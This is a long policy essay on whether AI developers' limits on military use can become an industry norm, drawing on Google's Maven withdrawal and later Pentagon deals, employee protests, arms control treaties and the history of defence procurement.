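Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. According to Fortune (2018), Google said its contract was only a test on non-classified images, and that the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". By April 2018 more than 3,000 employees had signed a petition against the contract, and by May about a dozen were resigning. Google's leaders resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract.

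The company also published AI principles that listed "applications we will not pursue", including surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. The same year, Google dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. It cited the principles but also said that it lacked certifications for part of the work, so the principles may have cost it less than the contract's full value.

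On the first test, Google's refusal remained a company policy rather than a norm, because competitors did not follow. Microsoft and Amazon said publicly in October 2018 that they would keep working with the military. Maven continued, and Palantir now sells it.

In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had walked away in 2018 and might do so again. Turner (2026), a researcher who campaigned inside Google against a new Pentagon deal, quotes the article in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Eight years after Google's refusal, it still affected how these officials expected Google to behave, but it had not changed what anyone expected of other companies.

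### The bans come off

Between January 2024 and February 2025, three developers loosened their rules on military work. On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a broader ban on using its models to harm people or develop weapons. After The Intercept noticed the change, OpenAI explained that it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies in November 2024, and by December OpenAI had a partnership with the arms maker Anduril on defence against drones.

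Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI unit Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. Turner reports that Hassabis later told staff the principles had not changed, because Google still asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner replies that a principle has to commit a company in advance, and that judging case by case commits it to nothing. He is right that something changed, because outsiders can point to a breach of a list of prohibited applications but not to a breach of a promise to weigh benefits against harms.

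Google began moving back towards military work well before it changed its principles, and the classified deal of April 2026 came late in that process. Before the deal, it had won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, as The Next Web notes, and in May 2025 it announced that the Pentagon had authorised one of its cloud products for secret workloads.

Thresholds can also work in this direction, because each developer that drops a ban makes the next one to do so less conspicuous. But all three developers faced the same pressures, including rivalry with China, the war in Ukraine and a growing defence market, so the order of events cannot show that one copied another. Either way, the bans did not last once the companies had incentives to drop them. OpenAI and Google gave public reasons for the change, though, which suggests that they still expected some people to object.

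### What the employees changed

Staff had less success after 2018. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its workforce, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Google took no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*.

The protests of 2026 were larger. The Decoder reported that more than 900 Google employees called on the company to support Anthropic's red lines. On 27 April more than 600, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject classified work altogether (AFP, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*, 2026), and Google signed its deal the same day.

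Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked current and former staff why their influence had shrunk. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said layoffs had weakened everyone's position, and that after 2018 Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it. By early May the letter had around a thousand signatures, about a quarter of the Maven petition's final count, although the company had roughly doubled in size.

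Google's leaders could also answer, as they could not in 2018, that OpenAI and xAI had already signed and that the company that had not was fighting a supply chain risk designation in court.

Turner thought pressure should come from Google's star engineers rather than from large numbers of staff, because the company could replace a hundred ordinary engineers but not a few of its stars. He concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons, as had Hassabis and DeepMind itself. About 250 colleagues signed a private petition asking Dean to intervene, and Turner drafted 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules that Google could have offered the Pentagon. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner doubts that Dean ever threatened to resign over the deal, but has no direct knowledge. Dean left Google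 in August, and no public information links his departure to the Pentagon. Turner's theory may be right, but nobody is known to have tested it.

Several people resigned over the deal. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on security, left in June, according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). Turner left the same month, and the researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori followed in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified settings. Google replied that it checks public-sector contracts against its policies and principles and gives staff ways to raise concerns, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026).

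None of these departures is known to have changed the wording of Google's contract. The protests may have delayed the deal, since the *New York Times* article linked some of the Pentagon's doubts about Google to the brief that Dean and others had signed. Turner also mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, which suggests that it still turns down work that is obviously about weapons. But an ethics review can do very little about a general-purpose model licensed for any lawful use, because the contract doesn't name a specific purpose to review.

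Protest achieved more at OpenAI. After its February deal, staff objected, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement, and the company announced stronger wording on surveillance within days. Because customers were protesting too, it is hard to know how much of this was due to employees. OpenAI had also publicly claimed to share Anthropic's red lines, so critics could compare the contract with that claim. Google's critics had less of a public commitment to cite, because the company had removed its pledge a year earlier.

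The protesters wanted different rules, so a competitor that wanted to follow the norm would first have to work out which rule it was. Anthropic was willing to do classified work with two exceptions. The April letter asked Google to do no classified work, on the grounds that the company could never check how the military used its models. Mayrhofer is a pacifist who objects to working for militaries engaged in "offensive warfare", according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*.

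They also lacked an organisation to speak for the field. In February Turner lobbied a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He says almost everyone in the hall raised a hand to support a statement backing Anthropic's right to do business freely. The association's interim director promised to poll the members, but Turner says the poll never took place and no statement appeared.

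### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

Refusals in other settings show what might happen if more developers also refused. In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company commissioned a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. He said the reviewers had looked at Microsoft's own business records, not the customer's data.

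This is the closest precedent for a developer enforcing a red line against a military. Microsoft applied an existing term to an existing customer without needing to read anything secret. But it acted only after journalists had found the evidence. By then, employees had been protesting for more than a year, and an earlier review had found no breach.

The refusal did not spread. According to The Guardian, the unit quickly moved the data and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. The newspaper later reported that Israel's large cloud contract with Google and Amazon bars the two companies from cutting off service, even if a customer breaks their terms. If so, Israel had anticipated this kind of refusal and ruled it out in the contract.

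Microsoft also did not clearly hold another customer to the same terms. In 2026 it filed a brief in support of Anthropic, which Google declined to do, but in May it joined the companies supplying AI to the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use". That contract may still include Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance. If it does not, Microsoft enforced the ban against a military unit whose business it could afford to lose, then dropped it for one of the largest customers in the world.

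### Drugs for executions

Drug makers went much further towards a norm. In 2010 American states that used lethal injection depended on sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic that only one American company, Hospira, made. Hospira planned to make it in Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that prisons would not get it for executions. The company could not give one and stopped production in January 2011. States turned to pentobarbital, made by the Danish company Lundbeck, which within months required its distributors not to supply prisons that carried out executions. In December 2011 the European Union restricted exports of such drugs. By the time Pfizer imposed its own controls in 2016, more than 20 companies had adopted similar ones.

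Refusal was therefore widespread among drug makers, and the companies that still supplied drugs for executions mostly tried to hide it. Several states passed laws to keep their suppliers' names secret. A seller that needs secrecy expects disapproval, which is at least as good a sign of a norm as a public excuse. The case is weaker on the test of incentives, because prisons bought so little that a large drug maker lost almost nothing by refusing them.

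Even so, executions continued. States bought from small pharmacies that mix drugs to order, switched to other sedatives, or changed the method. Alabama used nitrogen gas in January 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in March 2025. Executions fell from 52 in 2009 to 20 in 2016, partly for other reasons such as fewer death sentences, then rose above 40 in 2025. The companies delayed executions, made them harder to arrange, and kept their own products out of most of them, but they could not end them. Some of the replacements may have been crueller.

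If frontier developers all refused, a military would also look for substitutes, such as an open-weight model or one it paid a less careful company to build. A frontier model is much harder to copy than a sedative, so the substitute would probably remain worse for longer, which gives the developers more influence than the drug makers had. But the developers would be giving up a large customer that can punish them, whereas the drug makers risked only a trivial market and had the support of European law.

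### Is a norm forming or failing?

On a hopeful reading, a norm was emerging in 2026, because Anthropic's red lines, OpenAI's published text and Google's leaked terms all single out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Google even described opposition to these uses as a "consensus". If nobody cared about them, the Pentagon and Google would have had no reason to mention them in a contract that otherwise allows anything lawful. On Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning, their inclusion suggests an emerging norm. The Pentagon's hostility need not prevent the norm from spreading. Petrova argues from the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions that opposition from great powers can help a norm spread. In those cases, however, campaign groups and leading states were organising support, and no comparable coalition has formed around Anthropic.

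On the pessimistic reading, the wording does little to bind anyone. Google signed two months after OpenAI, and Nolan quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, as saying that Google's terms looked "strictly weaker". The DeepMind researcher she interviewed feared that such contracts would make it normal to hand over powerful models with few constraints, and that tightening the terms later would be much harder. On this view, the shared phrases make it easier for companies to sign, because executives can tell staff that the company still holds its principles.

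These readings partly concern different norms. One is about use, and holds that governments should not use AI against their own populations or let it kill without human control. Almost everyone involved, including Pentagon officials, claims to support some version of this norm, although they disagree about what its terms cover. The other is about supply, and holds that a developer should not sell a model without limits it can enforce. Only Anthropic has suffered consequences for upholding this second norm.

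The norm about supply also competes with the expectation that a company will not second-guess its government's lawful decisions. By May, eight companies had accepted terms consistent with that expectation, and Mistral's chief executive openly defends it in France. Even Anthropic seems influenced by it, since when Amodei refused the ultimatum, he took care to say that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. If the explanations companies give for their conduct are evidence of a norm, his statement is evidence of this one.

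The norm about use has probably reached the first of Finnemore and Sikkink's stages. The norm about supply has not spread beyond Anthropic, though the company's policy has been unusually durable, surviving heavier pressure than Google faced in 2025. The norm could still spread. The draft NSA contract reported in May, which barred the processing of Americans' data, would have shown other developers that the same department was willing to accept a firm limit. A second developer insisting on such a limit when its contract came up for renewal would do more to spread the norm than further statements of principle.

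A public breach would test Google's "consensus" more directly. Suppose journalists showed that an agency had used Gemini to profile thousands of protesters. Google could demand that the agency stop and could withhold its next model, much as Microsoft acted against Unit 8200. It could instead argue that the profiling did not count as mass surveillance, which would at least concede that mass surveillance is wrong. Or it could reply that the use was lawful and that the contract gives Google no say.

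## What do arms control agreements show?

States that sell dangerous technology face the same problem as an AI developer that refuses alone. A government that attaches conditions to the sale of a reactor or a missile achieves little if another government sells the same thing without them, and it may never learn how the buyer used the technology. States have been trying to solve these problems since 1945. Some of the limits they agreed on have held for decades, but negotiations over others failed before anyone signed.

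### Common conditions for nuclear sales

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. Canada and the United States had both required India to use their goods only for "peaceful purposes", and both had warned it that they would not regard any explosion as peaceful. India said its test was a peaceful nuclear explosion. The sale agreements did not define "peaceful", so in practice India decided what it meant. A military customer that agrees to use AI only for "lawful" purposes has much the same power to decide what that term covers.

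In 1975 seven supplier states, including the US and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 they published common conditions of sale. A buyer of listed equipment must promise not to make *any* nuclear explosive, which closed the gap India had used. The buyer must also admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, guard the material against theft, and ask the supplier before reselling the most sensitive items.

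Each government applies these guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export licences. Since 1992, members have told each other when they refuse to sell certain dual-use goods (civilian products that could also help to make a bomb). The other members are then expected to consult the one that refused before approving essentially the same sale. This rule addresses the risk that one member will make a sale another has refused.

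Inspection works fairly well because plutonium and enriched uranium are rare and measurable. A plant's operator declares how many kilograms it holds, and inspectors weigh the material, take samples and seal containers. If some is missing, the inspectors have grounds for suspicion whatever the operator says about its intentions.

The group has still had large failures. Pakistan built a bomb with the help of centrifuge designs taken from the Netherlands and parts bought from European companies. In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the members exempted India from their rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear sites to inspection. They had created the group in response to India's nuclear test, but by 2008 India was a valuable partner and a large market. Developers that agreed on common terms would face similar pressure to exempt the Pentagon.

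### The conditions the Pentagon sets as a seller

The US attaches end-use conditions to the weapons it exports, which limit what a buyer may do with them after delivery. The Arms Export Control Act allows sales for listed purposes, mainly self-defence and internal security. A foreign army needs American permission to use the equipment for anything else or to pass it on. Since 1996 the law has also required monitoring. The Pentagon checks government-to-government sales through its Golden Sentry programme, and the State Department checks commercial sales through Blue Lantern.

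For sensitive items such as Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, American officials visit the storage site and compare serial numbers with their records. These checks mainly show whether the buyer still has the missiles and is guarding them. The US government depends on intelligence, journalists or the victims to find out what the buyer fired them at.

So the Pentagon helps enforce a supplier's limits on other countries' armed forces while refusing to accept such limits itself. It can defend the difference, because Congress wrote the conditions on American exports, while Anthropic's executives wrote that company's limits. But many of America's allies operate under limits set by a supplier, which shows that a military can function under them.

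Enforcing the conditions has had drawbacks for the US. Turkey used American weapons when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and Congress imposed an arms embargo the following February. Turkey then took control of American military installations on its territory and founded Aselsan, now one of its largest arms companies. The US lifted the embargo in 1978 with Turkish troops still in Cyprus. In 1982 the Reagan administration stopped supplying cluster munitions to Israel after their use in Lebanon, and it kept the ban for about six years. The alleged breaches were public in both cases, but if a government used a model on a classified network to profile a crowd of protesters, nobody outside that network could see it.

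### Could developers agree on terms together?

Competition law doesn't stop governments from agreeing on export policy, but a court could treat a joint refusal by rival developers as an illegal boycott, as a court did with the trial lawyers' refusal in 1990. The nuclear suppliers' most useful practice is to tell each other which sales they have refused and then not make those sales themselves. This would be the riskiest practice for companies to copy, because they would look very much like a cartel.

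Developers have some safer options. Each can publish its terms and decide independently to copy a competitor's, because parallel conduct without an agreement is generally legal. They can lobby Congress together for a law, since the courts protect such lobbying as petitioning the government. They can also describe a plan to the Justice Department in advance and ask whether it would sue.

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets officials sponsor "voluntary agreements" among companies for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. But the government has to approve and supervise the agreement, so companies can't use the provision to bargain against an unwilling government.

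The closest example among private companies is a consortium that five makers of custom DNA formed in 2009. They agreed to screen both orders and customers so that nobody could easily buy the genes of a dangerous virus. They still competed on price, and American officials favoured screening. AI developers could probably do the same for technical standards, for example by agreeing on a test of whether a model is reliable enough to pick targets. If a model failed, its developer would have a reason to refuse that use, which the Pentagon would find harder to dismiss as one company's politics.

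### The chemical industry and the nerve gas ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, is the best example of companies helping write a ban. During the 1980s it emerged that Iraq had made chemical weapons with ingredients and equipment from Western companies, which embarrassed the whole chemical industry. Trade associations from the US, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators in Geneva, and companies opened their plants for trial inspections. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives publicly supported a ban.

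Around the same time, two American companies did something similar to what Anthropic did. The US Army needed thionyl chloride, an ordinary industrial chemical, to make a new nerve gas weapon. In 1990 its two potential American suppliers, Occidental Chemical and Mobay, refused to sell it for that purpose because of company policy. Press reports at the time said officials considered compelling them under the Defense Production Act. The question never reached a court because Presidents Bush and Gorbachev agreed in June to stop producing chemical weapons. The refusal probably succeeded because the government was already giving up the weapon.

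The companies did not want foreign inspectors to learn their trade secrets, so the treaty includes "managed access". A plant may cover unrelated equipment or restrict where inspectors take samples, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to address their concerns in another way. Similarly, an auditor of military AI with a security clearance could examine who approved each target without learning how the intelligence was obtained.

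The treaty also covers dual-use chemicals such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers use to make plastics. It allows toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes, and only in types and quantities that fit those purposes. A factory can keep phosgene to make plastics, but an army can't put it in shells. A rule for AI models could also depend on purpose, but inspectors would have no quantity of material to check against the stated purpose.

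Self-interest helped too. The treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out, and in 1997 American manufacturers warned the Senate that they could lose about $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26. By July 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Even this verification system, the most thorough in arms control, depends on governments being willing to accuse each other, and no state is known to have ever used its right to demand a surprise "challenge" inspection of another.

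### A ban on lasers that few armies wanted

In October 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, had campaigned for the ban for years. A Chinese state company was already offering such a weapon at arms fairs, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser. The Pentagon cancelled the Army's laser that autumn.

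The ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspectors, yet no army is known to have used them on a large scale since. Armies gave up little by complying. They kept their lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, and none had yet built its tactics around blinding people. Any army that started using blinding lasers would have put its own soldiers' eyes at risk.

The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons is worded narrowly, like OpenAI's ban on "intentional" surveillance. It bans only weapons "specifically designed" to blind and excludes blinding as an incidental effect of other military lasers. This gap has mattered little because few armies had a reason to exploit it. An intelligence agency has a much stronger reason to exploit a similar gap in a surveillance clause, because data collected incidentally is often useful.

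For autonomous weapons, the chance to act this early has probably passed. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that armies already automate some military functions, especially in Ukraine and the Middle East.

### Landmines, with and without the great powers

Armies had used anti-personnel mines for decades before the campaign against them. Talks first took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the same treaty that covers blinding lasers. The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and in 1996 the talks produced only modest restrictions. That October, Canada invited willing states to write a complete ban outside the convention and return to Ottawa to sign it within 14 months. Their negotiating rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed the ban in December 1997.

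Campaigners also approached manufacturers. In 1997 Human Rights Watch named 47 American companies that had helped make mines or their parts, and 17 of them promised to stop. The promises gave the campaign publicity, but the other 30 companies could have supplied all the parts the Pentagon needed, so only governments could shut down the market.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty report on their own compliance, and researchers from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines publish a yearly check. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost disappeared. But the US, Russia and China never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving, after Russia had laid mines across much of Ukraine. They had accepted the ban when they felt fairly safe, and they left once they thought they might have to stop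 a Russian invasion. Hegseth's description of military AI as a race suggests he would reason the same way about autonomous weapons.

### The scientists and the bomb

The earliest attempt at nuclear control began with employees of the atomic bomb project. In June 1945 seven scientists at its Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government a report against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed first demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control, and that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years.

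A panel of four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use of the atomic bomb. It added that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in atomic energy and no special competence in political or military problems. The Pentagon now says much the same about AI companies, but the legal position has changed because Anthropic owns Claude. Franck's group could only send a memo, since the government already had the bomb.

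In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work. The plan's drafters thought inspection alone would not be enough, because a country could convert a civilian plant to weapons production too quickly. The US would give up its bombs only once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the US to destroy its bombs first and discuss inspection later. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The plan had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

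### How AI models differ from weapons

**Software is easy to copy.** A country that buys a reactor needs fuel and spare parts, which gives the seller some continuing influence, but a copied model needs neither. In the 1990s the US tried to control strong encryption as if it were a weapon. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread across the internet anyway, and his supporters legally exported its source code as a printed book. The government largely gave up in 2000. Frontier models are easier to control than PGP in that training them takes huge numbers of scarce chips and most leading developers keep their weights on guarded servers. The export order of June 2026 quickly made Anthropic suspend Mythos 5. Copying undermines control mainly when someone has published or stolen a model's weights.

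**One model has many uses.** The laser ban could cover a specific device, but a treaty that banned a model because it can pick targets would also take it away from the clerks who use GenAI.mil for spreadsheets. A workable limit has to apply to a purpose, as the chemical ban does, or to the whole weapon system that includes the model.

**Military use of AI is hard to inspect.** An inspector can count missiles, but a weapon's autonomy may be a software setting. A drone could require an operator's approval to fire while the inspector watches and stop requiring it an hour later, with no visible change. Tamper-resistant logs might help, but a state at war is unlikely to show them to its enemies.

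**Private companies hold the technology.** In 1946 the US government could offer to hand over its nuclear plants because it owned them. An AI treaty today would bind states, which would then have to pass laws that bind developers. Private ownership adds that step, but the companies also give governments expertise and are sometimes allies, as the chemical manufacturers were. The ICRC still gives governments the main job of setting limits, as in its blog post *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must*.

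### The talks in Geneva

Members of the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that three years of informal meetings led them to create a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016. They later asked the group to write "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

*Rolling text* (2025), the December draft from the GGE on LAWS, describes a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Like the Pentagon's definition, this could cover a cloud model that sends coordinates straight to missiles. The group revised the draft in 2026, so the final wording may differ.

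*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text in early September. The countries still interpreted it differently. A United Nations transcript records Türkiye's understanding that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards, and that the work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

Many other governments did want a treaty. By August more than 70 had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's text, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). On 29 October the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations. The US, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China was among nine states that abstained, Excélsior reports. China says it supports a binding agreement once conditions are right,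 but a French analyst quoted by the newspaper calls this position calculated ambiguity. The US had voted for a milder resolution in 2023. By October 2026 it was proposing a five-year process that would lead to a non-binding document.

General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding, so attention moved to the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November with a dispute over the agenda. Russia wanted to limit the European Union and other observers to a single session at the end of the week, according to Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* ("Who decides to fire?"), and the procedural objections led to some formal meetings being cancelled.

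Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 states supported binding rules. The US, Russia and Israel argued that the existing laws of war were enough, and their opposition blocked the proposal because decisions required consensus.

Shortly after four in the morning on 21 November, the conference agreed on a compromise that Peru had helped broker. States will spend 2027 and 2028 writing an instrument and will settle its legal status afterwards. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the mandate uses "elaborate" instead.

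News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Campaigners quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) saw the outcome as another two-year delay. Nakamitsu is right that the talks moved forward, because states had previously agreed only to discuss what an instrument might contain. But the opponents conceded very little, since they can still block a binding text in 2028 and can build the weapons in the meantime.

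Supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as the opponents of landmines did, or use the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took it to the Assembly, which adopted it by a vote within a week. Al Bayan notes that observers are already calling for a separate track if the deadlock continues. A treaty made outside the CCW might establish a strong rule among its members, but the US would almost certainly not join.

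### What a treaty would change in an "all lawful uses" contract

An all-lawful-uses clause becomes stricter when the law does, so a treaty that adopted the rules the ICRC wants would tighten it. These rules would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects are unpredictable. They would restrict other autonomous weapons by type of target, area and length of operation, and require a way to switch them off.

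Suppose an army connects a cloud model to its missiles and nobody approves individual strikes. If the model selects soldiers as targets, the use would be illegal and therefore outside the contract, even if the developer had never asked for a limit. If it selects missile launchers, the use could be legal, but only within a stated area and for a stated time. A contracting officer could write those limits into the specification, and a tester could check them. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, made a similar point at an event listed by UNODA, the UN disarmament office. It described procurement as the stage at which states carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact.

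The effect on the developer could be even greater. The chemical and landmine treaties forbid their members to assist anyone in a banned activity, and the American law implementing the chemical treaty makes such assistance a crime for both companies and individuals. Under a similar law on autonomous weapons, a developer that refused to help with a banned use would be obeying the government's own rules, so officials would struggle to call the refusal a veto or a supply chain risk.

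For the Pentagon, all of this depends on the US joining the treaty. The president would have to support it, two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it, and Congress would probably have to pass a law to apply it to companies. If the document that emerges in 2028 is non-binding, as Washington wants, "all lawful uses" will mean what it meant before, unless the Pentagon chooses to copy the new limits into its own directive on autonomous weapons. The delegates in Geneva postponed deciding whether the document will be binding, and that decision matters more for these contracts than most of the wording they will spend two years discussing.

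Britain, France or Germany might join a treaty that the US rejects. The same model, under the same clause, could then lawfully choose human targets for an American unit but not for the allied unit beside it. Members of the landmine treaty already have this problem when they fight alongside American forces. They can take part in joint operations, but their soldiers may not help lay mines.

Even a strong treaty would not address Anthropic's other red line. The CCW covers weapons used in armed conflict, so nothing under discussion in Geneva would stop an agency from using a model to profile people at a protest.

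## What does the history of defence contracting show?

Defenders of the Pentagon's position argue that companies that sell to a military do not tell it how to use what it buys. If they are right, Anthropic was asking for limits that no ordinary supplier gets.

### The case for the claim

An aircraft maker doesn't choose which wars its customer fights, for good reasons. A commander needs to know before a battle that equipment will work for any lawful order. A modern fighter contains parts from more than a thousand companies, and if each company prohibited one use, planners would have to check all of their contracts before every mission. The supplier also lacks the classified information that might justify a use it objects to.

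Andrew Hunter, then head of Air Force acquisition, said in 2023 that the service expects what it buys to support combat when necessary. But Copp (2023), in *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat*, reports that until a dispute over Ukraine there had been little focus on whether contracts needed to say so. This custom had rarely needed writing down because when the Pentagon orders a bomber, it writes the specification and pays for the development, so both sides know what the bomber is for. A commercial product, however, comes with terms that the seller wrote for other customers.

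### Starting from the seller's licence

Congress has told agencies since 1994 to buy commercial products where practicable. As a result, agencies usually buy on commercial terms and add only the clauses that the law requires or that fit standard commercial practice, according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four trade groups filed for Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit.

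The federal purchasing rules are more specific about software. Under *12.212 Computer software*, as it stood in March 2026, an agency takes the licence the seller customarily offers the public, if it is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. The Pentagon's supplement contains nearly the same rule, *227.7202-1 Policy*. A typical conflict with federal law is a clause that makes the customer cover the seller's legal costs without limit, because an agency cannot promise money Congress has not approved.

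The exception for needs is much broader. The Pentagon can decide that it needs a model for every lawful mission, and the rule does not require it to buy from a seller that disagrees. The trade groups are therefore right that arguing over a seller's terms is a normal part of procurement, but that does not entitle sellers to have their terms accepted.

### Copies and missions

Under *27.405-3 Commercial computer software*, a contract for commercial software must also address the government's rights to use, disclose, modify, distribute and reproduce it. Limits on reproduction mostly protect the seller's income, and the buyer can usually remove them by paying. The US Navy installed 3D viewing software from the German company Bitmanagement on more than 400,000 computers without keeping to the licence. Bitmanagement sued, and in 2022 a court awarded it $154,400, a tiny fraction of its claim. The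 dispute was about how much the Navy owed, not what it used the software for.

A limit on missions works differently, because it can forbid one use of a copy and allow another, and the buyer may not be able to pay to remove it. Some commercial software has such limits. Sun Microsystems, which created the Java programming language, released some code on condition that users promise not to control aircraft or run nuclear plants with it. Sun was worried about reliability, as Anthropic was in the case of lethal autonomous warfare. But Sun's code was a minor component that a buyer could replace, so a military customer had little reason to fight over the promise.

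### The F-35 and the data to repair it

Limits on repair are usually about money too, but they can leave equipment unusable while the two sides argue. To fix a complex weapon, a military needs technical data such as drawings, test procedures and software documentation. The government's rights to this data depend largely on who paid for the development, but it is entitled to most of what it needs for operation and maintenance whoever paid. That entitlement does not cover detailed manufacturing data. The government also has to order the data in the contract, because having rights to it does not guarantee that the company will deliver it.

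When Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, the Pentagon planned to have the company support the aircraft throughout its life, so it bought little of the technical data needed for maintenance. The armed services later wanted to do more of the maintenance themselves, but Lockheed treated much of the data as its own property. The government had given up its best chance to bargain for the data by choosing the aircraft first. The Pentagon could still offer more money or threaten to write stricter terms for the next aircraft, but it could not take its fighters to a competitor for repair.

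In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that only about 55% of the F-35 fleet could perform its missions that March. It listed lack of technical data, shortages of spare parts and delays in opening military repair depots among the causes. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, called the original arrangement "acquisition malpractice" and said it would not be repeated with the next fighter.

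Hegseth drew a similar lesson, and in April 2025 he told the Army to seek a right to repair in its contracts. Both houses of Congress passed repair provisions that year, but the final defence bill left them out after contractors objected.

Both sides of the argument about AI can cite the F-35. Lockheed never objected to a mission, yet its control of the data probably hindered the military more than Anthropic's two red lines did, since Amodei knew of no operation that the red lines had obstructed. But the experience also gives the department good reason to dislike any arrangement that requires a supplier's consent.

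### DuPont's terms for the bomb

Late in 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked the chemical company DuPont to build and run plants to make plutonium for an atomic bomb. DuPont was reluctant. A Senate inquiry in the 1930s had examined its profits from the First World War, and critics had called it a "merchant of death".

DuPont agreed, but on unusual terms. It refused any profit beyond a fee of one dollar, and would not keep patents from the work or stay in the atomic business after the war. It agreed to build a pilot plant in Tennessee but not to run it, so the University of Chicago had to run it instead. It also required the government to cover its losses if something went wrong.

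Groves accepted these terms because he thought no other company could do the job in time. He could appeal to DuPont's patriotism. The government also had wartime powers to compel industry, but an unwilling company would have been a poor choice to design a kind of plant nobody had built before. DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State and handed them to General Electric in 1946. In 1950 DuPont agreed to build another plant for the government, again for a fee of one dollar.

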